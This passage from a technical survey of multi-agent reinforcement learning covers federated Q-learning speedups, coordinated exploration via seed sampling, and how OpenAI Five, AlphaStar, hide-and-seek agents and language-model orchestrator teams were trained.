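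| FedSynQ | 1,000 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{13}$ | 100,000 |
| Fed-DVR-Q | 1,000 | $10^6$ | $10^9$ | 100 |

Fed-DVR-Q gets the full thousandfold speedup over the best single learner, with the same total number of samples. Including the theorem's constants raises its 100 rounds to more than 10,000. Salgia and Chi increased the number of learners from 5 to 25 in a test with three states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$. The samples each learner needed fell in proportion, while communication per learner stayed the same.

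Real robots are never quite identical, which makes frequent communication more important. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024) shows that when the environments differ, the linear speedup is guaranteed only if the learners make few enough updates between communication rounds. With more updates than that, the bound on samples per learner grows with the number of updates per round and no longer falls as learners are added.

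Differences in behaviour, however, can help. Woo and colleagues also study learners that have no simulator and each follow their own policy. No single learner has to visit every state, as long as the group covers them all. Averaging their estimates equally can work badly. If only one learner in a thousand visits a state, averaging its estimate with 999 unchanged ones divides its update by a thousand. Giving more weight to learners that visited the state more often restores the linear speedup. The policies are fixed in advance, though, so the learners never have to decide who explores what.

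### Why optimistic learners copy one another

Suppose 128 learners face the combination lock with two actions and 50 steps. They know that the lock is deterministic and that one wrong action ruins the attempt. A single optimistic learner opens it after at most 50 failures, because each failure reveals the right action at one more step.

If all 128 learners are optimistic and share their data after every episode, they have the same visit counts and compute the same bonuses. They also choose the same actions unless they break ties differently. The group may then need 50 failed rounds too, and 127 of the 128 episodes in each round add nothing.

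The learners can do better by dividing up the work. In each round they try all 128 combinations of the next seven unknown actions, so one of them gets all seven right. They open the lock within eight rounds, about six times as fast as a single learner. But together they play up to 1,024 episodes, while the single learner plays at most 51.

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, list three requirements for exploring efficiently as a group:

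- Adaptivity: each learner makes use of the others' data as soon as it arrives.
- Commitment: a learner carries out plans that take several steps to reveal anything.
- Diversity: the learners divide up what there is to explore.

Optimism doesn't make parallel learners explore differently from one another. Posterior sampling does, because each learner draws its own plausible environment, but a learner that keeps its draw for a whole episode ignores what the others discover in the meantime. If it makes a new draw at every step, it can adapt to those discoveries, but it may also abandon a plan halfway through purely by chance.

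Their solution, seed sampling, is to fix the randomness instead of the environment. Each learner draws a set of random numbers, its seed, once at the start. For an unknown reward with a normal distribution, learner $k$ with seed $z_k$ acts as if the reward were

$$\hat\theta_k=\mu_t+\sigma_t z_k ,$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation given all the data so far. Suppose these start at 0 and 10. A learner with a seed of 1.2 assumes a reward of 12, and one with a seed of −0.5 assumes −5, so they explore different things. Once shared data has changed the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 1, they assume 4.2 and 2.5. Both have adapted, and neither changes its mind without new data.

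### The experiments on coordination

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy tested these methods with agents that start at random times, play one episode each and share data immediately. They compared seed sampling with an optimistic method based on UCRL2 and with posterior sampling that draws a new sample at every step.

In the first environment, agents start in the middle of a chain of 100 positions. The reward is 100 at one end, -100 at the other, and -1 for each step in between. Agents that made a new draw at every step wandered back and forth, and adding more of them didn't help. The optimistic agents all headed for the same end, which worked well because reaching either end reveals which one has the positive reward.

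In the second environment, each agent chooses one of ten separate paths and learns that path's reward only at the end. The optimistic agents all chose the path with the most uncertain reward. The optimistic method needed 100,000 agents to get the average regret per agent as low as seed sampling did with 100.

This thousandfold difference depends on the design of the test. The standard deviations of the ten rewards range only from 10.05 to 10.49, so the optimistic agents crowd onto a path that is barely more promising than the others. The noise in an observed reward has a standard deviation of only 1, so they learn nearly everything about that path from a single visit.

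In the third, less extreme test, ten thousand agents looked for the best ten-step route through a random network of 100 points. Optimism had 49.9% more regret than seed sampling, and making a new draw at every step had 191% more.

Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy (2018) extended seed sampling to neural networks in *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained up to 30 networks on shared data, adding different fixed random noise to the rewards for each. The task was to swing up a pole attached to a cart and balance it, with no reward until the pole was upright and steady. In 30 seconds of simulated time, 100 DQN agents that took random actions 10% of the time never received a reward, while the seed-sampling agents quickly learned the task. The test did not include an optimistic method with neural networks, so it shows an advantage only over random exploration.

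### Optimism with many learners

Optimism has better guarantees over long runs. *Federated UCBVI* (2024) gives an average regret per learner of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K/M}$ when $M$ learners play $K$ episodes each, plus a term for differences between their environments. If the environments are identical, the learners' total regret is about $\sqrt{SAH^3KM}$, the same as for one learner that plays all $KM$ episodes. In *Federated Q-Learning*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove a linear speedup in regret for two versions of Q-learning, if the run is long enough. Communication grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends this kind of result to optimistic learners in linear MDPs.

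These proofs are compatible with the experiments because copying does little harm when outcomes are noisy. If judging an action takes 400 tries, 100 learners that all try it in the same round do a quarter of the necessary work. Copying wastes samples when one round supplies far more tries than the group needs, as in a deterministic lock. In a long run, this waste matters mostly near the beginning.

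*Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret per learner also falls as $1/\sqrt M$ when learners explore by adding random noise to their value estimates. The bound for federated UCBVI has the same dependence on $M$, so the two bounds don't show that randomness is better. To save memory, the randomized algorithm keeps only the data from the latest episode, which multiplies the usual regret bound by $\sqrt K$. The bound then grows in proportion to $K$, so it guarantees an improvement from adding learners but none from playing more episodes.

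Learners can also avoid copying each other by accounting for results that are still pending. In a linear bandit, the uncertainty about an arm depends on which arms the learners have pulled, not on the rewards. A method in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) uses this for posterior sampling. It chooses an arm for one learner, reduces the uncertainty as if the result were already in, and then chooses for the next. Its regret matches that of a single learner with the same total number of pulls, apart from a burn-in term. An optimistic bandit learner could shrink its bonuses in the same way. This is harder in an MDP with random transitions, because nobody knows in advance which states a learner will reach.

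### Learning in few rounds

Even perfect coordination can't reduce learning to a single round. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, prove this with a version of the combination lock. Their learners have to map an environment well enough to plan for any reward that someone might specify later. In each round, $M$ learners can find only about $\log_AM$ further actions of the code, so learning in $\rho$ rounds takes at least on the order of

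$$\frac{A^{(H-1)/\rho}}{\rho}$$

learners. With two actions and 50 steps, a single round would take about $6\times10^{14}$ learners.

With $H$ rounds, a number of learners polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$ is enough. The algorithm by Barnea and colleagues explores one step of the episode per round. It uses the transitions estimated so far to plan a route to each state that is not too hard to reach, and assigns every learner a random state and action to investigate. These different goals make the learners diverse, and the algorithm needs no bonuses.

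The bound of $S^6H^6A/\varepsilon^2$ parallel learners is about $10^{23}$ for 100 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 50 and an error close to 1. A single learner can learn the same task in about $10^{10}$ episodes. Barnea and colleagues leave open whether parallel learning requires more samples or their analysis is too loose.

Confidence bounds can also work in few rounds, although methods based on bonuses have been called inherently sequential. In *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the algorithm fixes the lengths of all batches in advance and plays one policy, possibly a random mixture, throughout each batch. Any number of learners can therefore share a batch's episodes. Before each batch, the algorithm discards every policy whose highest plausible value is below the lowest plausible value of some other policy. It then plays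 a mixture of the remaining policies that visits all the states and actions those policies might use.

For large $K$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, as for the best sequential algorithms, with about $H+\log_2\log_2K$ batches. The double logarithm arises because the batches can grow very quickly. After $t$ episodes, the remaining policies lose about $1/\sqrt t$ per episode, ignoring other factors, so a batch of $\sqrt{Kt}$ episodes adds about $\sqrt K$ to the regret. With 20 million episodes, the first such batch has about 4,500 episodes, the second 300,000 and the third 2.4 million. The other $H$ or so batches are used to learn how to reach the states at each step.

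For a horizon of 50, the batch algorithm uses about 55 batches, while MVP may change its policy 1.2 million times in the same number of episodes. Although MVP's updates are rare, it still isn't easy to run in parallel, because it checks its visit counts after every episode to determine when to change its policy. But with 100 states and 10 actions, the batch algorithm has a burn-in of about $10^{33}$ episodes, before which its regret bound guarantees nothing.

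## What large multi-agent training runs have used

The largest multi-agent training runs put several learning agents into each game and run thousands of games at once. None of them has the kind of guarantee that the proofs provide. They succeeded with enormous amounts of simulated experience and several shortcuts that made the problem smaller.

### Three systems from 2019

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. In this video game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, and each hero typically has 8,000 to 80,000 actions to choose from.

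DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players each command an army. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

The third system, described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), plays hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers.

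| System | Learning agents | Experience | Starting policy | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | five heroes per team, one shared network | 45,000 years of play | scratch | random actions, varied games, self-play |
| AlphaStar | 12 separate networks | about 13,000 years of play (estimate) | imitation of human games | human strategies, a league of opponents |
| Hide-and-seek | two to six, one shared network | 380 million episodes to the fifth of six stages | scratch | random actions, varied rooms, self-play |

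The 45,000 years come from OpenAI (2019) and amount to about 10 trillion steps, or half a billion games. The AlphaStar figure follows from its processing speed. Each of the 12 learners processed 50,000 steps per second for 44 days and used every step twice, so each received 95 billion new steps. At an average of 0.37 seconds of game time per step, that is about 1,100 years per learner. The 380 million hide-and-seek episodes have 240 steps each, or 91 billion steps in total.

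The last column lists no bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. OpenAI Five trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random regardless of what it has already tried. In small tests, early training was slower without this bonus but did not fail completely.

Berner and colleagues also made rare successes more common. The game contains a powerful creature called Roshan, and early agents lost to it so reliably that they would have learned to avoid it permanently. The researchers therefore set its health randomly between zero and the full value, so that weak agents sometimes won. Lower health reduced the number of correct actions needed to win, like shortening a combination lock. The agents also earned rewards for collecting gold or damaging buildings. In a small test that rewarded only the final result, agents still learned to beat a scripted opponent, but they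 needed many more samples.

### Self-play as a curriculum

In self-play, an agent plays against copies of itself. It wins about half its games, and a result is most informative when the odds are even. A beginner that plays a champion loses every game and learns almost nothing from the results. Because the opponent improves along with the agent, the games stay at a useful level of difficulty without anyone designing a sequence of tasks.

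In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes after about 25 million episodes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps in place far away. (A run with the standard settings took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach this stage.) By 380 million episodes, the seekers had found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected to be possible. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area.

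Baker and colleagues compared these agents with agents that earned a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. The bonus produced a lot of box-moving when the visit counts covered only the positions of the boxes, but much less when they covered everything the agents could observe. A count-based bonus therefore worked well only if a person first chose which parts of the state to count.

This comparison somewhat favours self-play, since boxes decide the outcome in hide-and-seek and the other agents had no signal that boxes mattered. A fairer test is whether the skills help on other tasks. Agents trained on hide-and-seek did only slightly better than both alternatives on three of five new tasks.

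### Why AlphaStar needed a league

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving, even when each new agent beats the one before. For example, if an agent learns to play rock, its successor learns to play paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. StarCraft has many such cycles between strategies.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of its strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium. But most old versions soon become too weak for the agent to learn from, so AlphaStar plays more often against opponents it tends to lose to. With weights of $(1-w)^2$, where $w$ is AlphaStar's win rate against an opponent, it is 25 times as likely to play an opponent it beats half the time as one it beats 90% of the time.

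Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in shorter runs of 10 billion steps on one map. Plain self-play produced a strong agent, rated 1,519, but its win rate against the past version it handled worst averaged only 46%. Mixing self-play with weighted games against past versions raised that win rate to 71% and the rating only to 1,540, so the main benefit was that the agent forgot less about how to beat its past versions.

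The full league also trains opponents to find weaknesses. It has one main agent for each of the game's three races. Three "main exploiters" look for ways to beat the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" look for strategies that beat the whole league. Adding both kinds to the short runs raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. But nine of the 12 learners were exploiters, so about three quarters of the experience in the main run went into training them.

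A league can't supply strategies that none of its agents discovers. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse when it starts building aircraft, until it learns to use them, and random actions almost never produce the thousands of correct steps needed to get there. AlphaStar overcomes this with 971,000 recorded human games. It first learns to imitate them, and training then penalizes it for moving far from the imitation and sometimes rewards it for following a human build order.

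Without human data, an agent in the short runs reached a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Imitation alone gave 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point added only 84 points. Human games helped most by providing this starting point, which raised the result of reinforcement learning by 871 points. Using them during training as well, through the penalty and the build orders, added another 520.

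### Language models trained as a team

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same kind of training to teams of language models. In many of these teams, a model called the orchestrator splits a task into parts and hands them to sub-agents.

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train both kinds of agent together, as separate models. A main agent plans and writes the final answer, and a sub-agent searches the web for it. Their method, M-GRPO, extends GRPO to both agents:

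1. The team makes eight attempts at each question.
2. The main agent's reward depends on the format and correctness of its final answer.
3. The sub-agent's reward combines the format of its report, the correctness of the main agent's answer, and another language model's rating of the report.
4. Each model learns from how its rewards compare with the average for its own role.

The main agent may call the sub-agent any number of times, which makes it hard to form batches of equal size. M-GRPO therefore randomly copies or drops reports until each attempt has exactly eight. With eight attempts per question, that makes 64 reports, but if the main agent asked for two reports per attempt, only 16 of them are different. All 64 depend on the same eight verdicts about the final answer, which together carry at most eight bits of information.

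On three benchmarks that require web research, training both models gave better results than either training only the main agent or training a single agent.

Training one agent at a time is simpler. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025) does this with three agents that answer questions about tables. It first trains the planner, then a coder that works from the trained planner's plans, and finally the agent that writes the answer. Each agent learns while its partners stay fixed, as in Nash-CA, but the procedure goes through the team only once.

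Other projects train only the orchestrator. In *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), the sub-agents stay frozen and count as part of the environment. The orchestrator earns rewards for good results, low cost and complete plans. During training, it tries alternative decisions from the same point in a task, so any difference between their results comes from the decision or from later chance. *AOrchestra* (2026) also uses a trainable orchestrator, which calls sub-agents as tools and receives a penalty for cost.

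The largest published example is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls it the clearest public case of a trained orchestrator. It can direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor, K2.6, can direct up to 300 through 4,000. K2.5's training included auxiliary rewards that faded to zero. We can't work out how many episodes it took to train the orchestrator from the size of the team it directs, just as we can't work out M-GRPO's total number of attempts from its eight attempts per question.

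### Sharing credit

When a team succeeds, each agent has to learn whether its own actions helped. OpenAI Five used a simple rule with a setting called team spirit, $\tau$. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\rho_i+\tau\bar\rho .$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau=0.3$, the first receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each. With $\tau=1$, all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the team's real goal, but it adds noise because each hero's reward then depends on four other players. In small tests, $\tau=0$ worked best at the start of training and 0.5 somewhat later. OpenAI Five's developers raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 over its training run.

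Language-model teams need finer credit assignment, because a single attempt can contain dozens of actions by different agents. *ExRole* (2026) gives every agent the team's advantage and adds a separate reward each turn for only the role that acted. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) trains the orchestrator on feedback from its sub-agents, because the final reward arrives only after several sub-agents have finished.

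Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide credit by what each agent adds to every possible group. Suppose a searcher alone succeeds 40% of the time, a coder alone 20%, and both together 80%. The searcher adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it joins the coder, so its credit is the average, 50. The coder's credit is 30. Ten agents can form 1,024 possible groups, and testing them all would take about a thousand times as many episodes. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the SHARP method tests only a sample of the groups.

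The same survey describes a problem with comparing all agents' rewards to one average. If a coder's rewards are usually near 0.2 and a searcher's near 0.8, an average of 0.5 makes nearly everything the coder does look bad and nearly everything the searcher does look good. M-GRPO avoids this by using a separate average for each role.

Some decisions still have hardly any training signal of their own. Of the 84 works Zhang collected up to May 2026, only one estimates how the result would have changed without a particular message, and none uses reinforcement learning to train the decision of when to stop.

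### Teams that coordinate only at run time

A large team of language models can work together without having trained together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents from Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They started from a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the argument and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. The agents claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database, and combined their files with the version-control system Git.

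This coordination happens at run time and comes from the prompt, the roles and the shared tools. The number of agents does not measure how many episodes a team would need to learn to cooperate. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run several agents in parallel, but Zhang notes that whether the companies trained them to coordinate cannot be determined from the public material.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that its agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An orchestrator with frozen sub-agents is in the first situation.

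### How practice shrinks the problem

Half a billion games is far fewer than the worst case requires. For an environment whose rules stay the same throughout, the worst-case formula for the number of games is $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$. With 8,000 actions and an error of 5% of the largest possible total reward, that is 3.2 million games per state. OpenAI Five's experience would then be enough for about 160 states, and Dota 2 has vastly more. This calculation also covers only one hero, and a controller that chose for all five would have more than $10^{19}$ joint actions.

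Shared parameters help because one network learns from every hero's experience. The network also takes the hero's identity as an input, so the heroes can still behave differently. In hide-and-seek, sharing reduced the number of samples needed, but agents with separate networks still went through the same six stages.

Centralized training gives the learner information that the agents lack when they play. For example, AlphaStar's value estimates use the opponent's observations during training. In a test against fixed opponents, using them raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. Better estimates reduce the noise in each update, but the agents still have to find good combinations of actions by playing.

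Freezing the sub-agents has the largest effect on how the theory applies. It makes them part of the environment, so the orchestrator faces an ordinary MDP and the number of joint actions no longer matters. But the orchestrator can then learn only the best way to use the sub-agents as they are, and it will never find an improvement that requires two agents to change together. The better results from training both models in M-GRPO are consistent with this.

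Human data reduces the amount of search needed. In the worst case, a good strategy could be anywhere, but AlphaStar starts with a policy learned from human games that already plays better than 84% of ranked players. Starting from a pretrained language model gives the same kind of advantage.

The developers also simplified the games or used their structure. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, and scripts bought its items. Both Dota 2 and StarCraft II are contests between two sides, and finding a Nash equilibrium is tractable in two-player zero-sum games, though not in games generally. A game among five separate companies with partly conflicting interests would not have this advantage.

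These training runs gave no guarantee against untested opponents. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, but 29 teams found ways to beat it. AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, so those games didn't test whether people could learn to exploit it.

### What a single run can't show

A successful run shows that a certain amount of experience was enough, but a better method, or even the same one, might need less. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. It used about a fifth of the computing power and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Based on its batch size and number of updates, Rerun took roughly 2 trillion steps, compared with 10 trillion for the original.

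The original OpenAI Five trained for ten months while the game, the network and the settings changed, and much of its experience therefore went into developing the system. Rerun's smaller figure excludes that experience, although Rerun depended on what the developers had learned from it.

The training method accounts for some of the remaining experience. When OpenAI's learner used each sample two or three times instead of once, early training took about twice as long, so the developers kept generating new games. Running more games in parallel saved time but used more samples. With eight times as much data per update, the agent reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast, so it used about three times as much data in total. A developer who had to pay for every game would have chosen differently and used fewer samples.

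The three projects don't show whether optimism would have helped. Testing that would take runs that differ only in how they explore, with the same budget and several repetitions. The controlled tests by Berner and colleagues covered only about the first week of training and used an eighth of Rerun's batch size. AlphaStar's controlled tests used about a tenth of the steps that each learner took in the main run. A method that makes little difference in the first week could still matter later, when the strategies left to discover are the ones random play is least likely to find.
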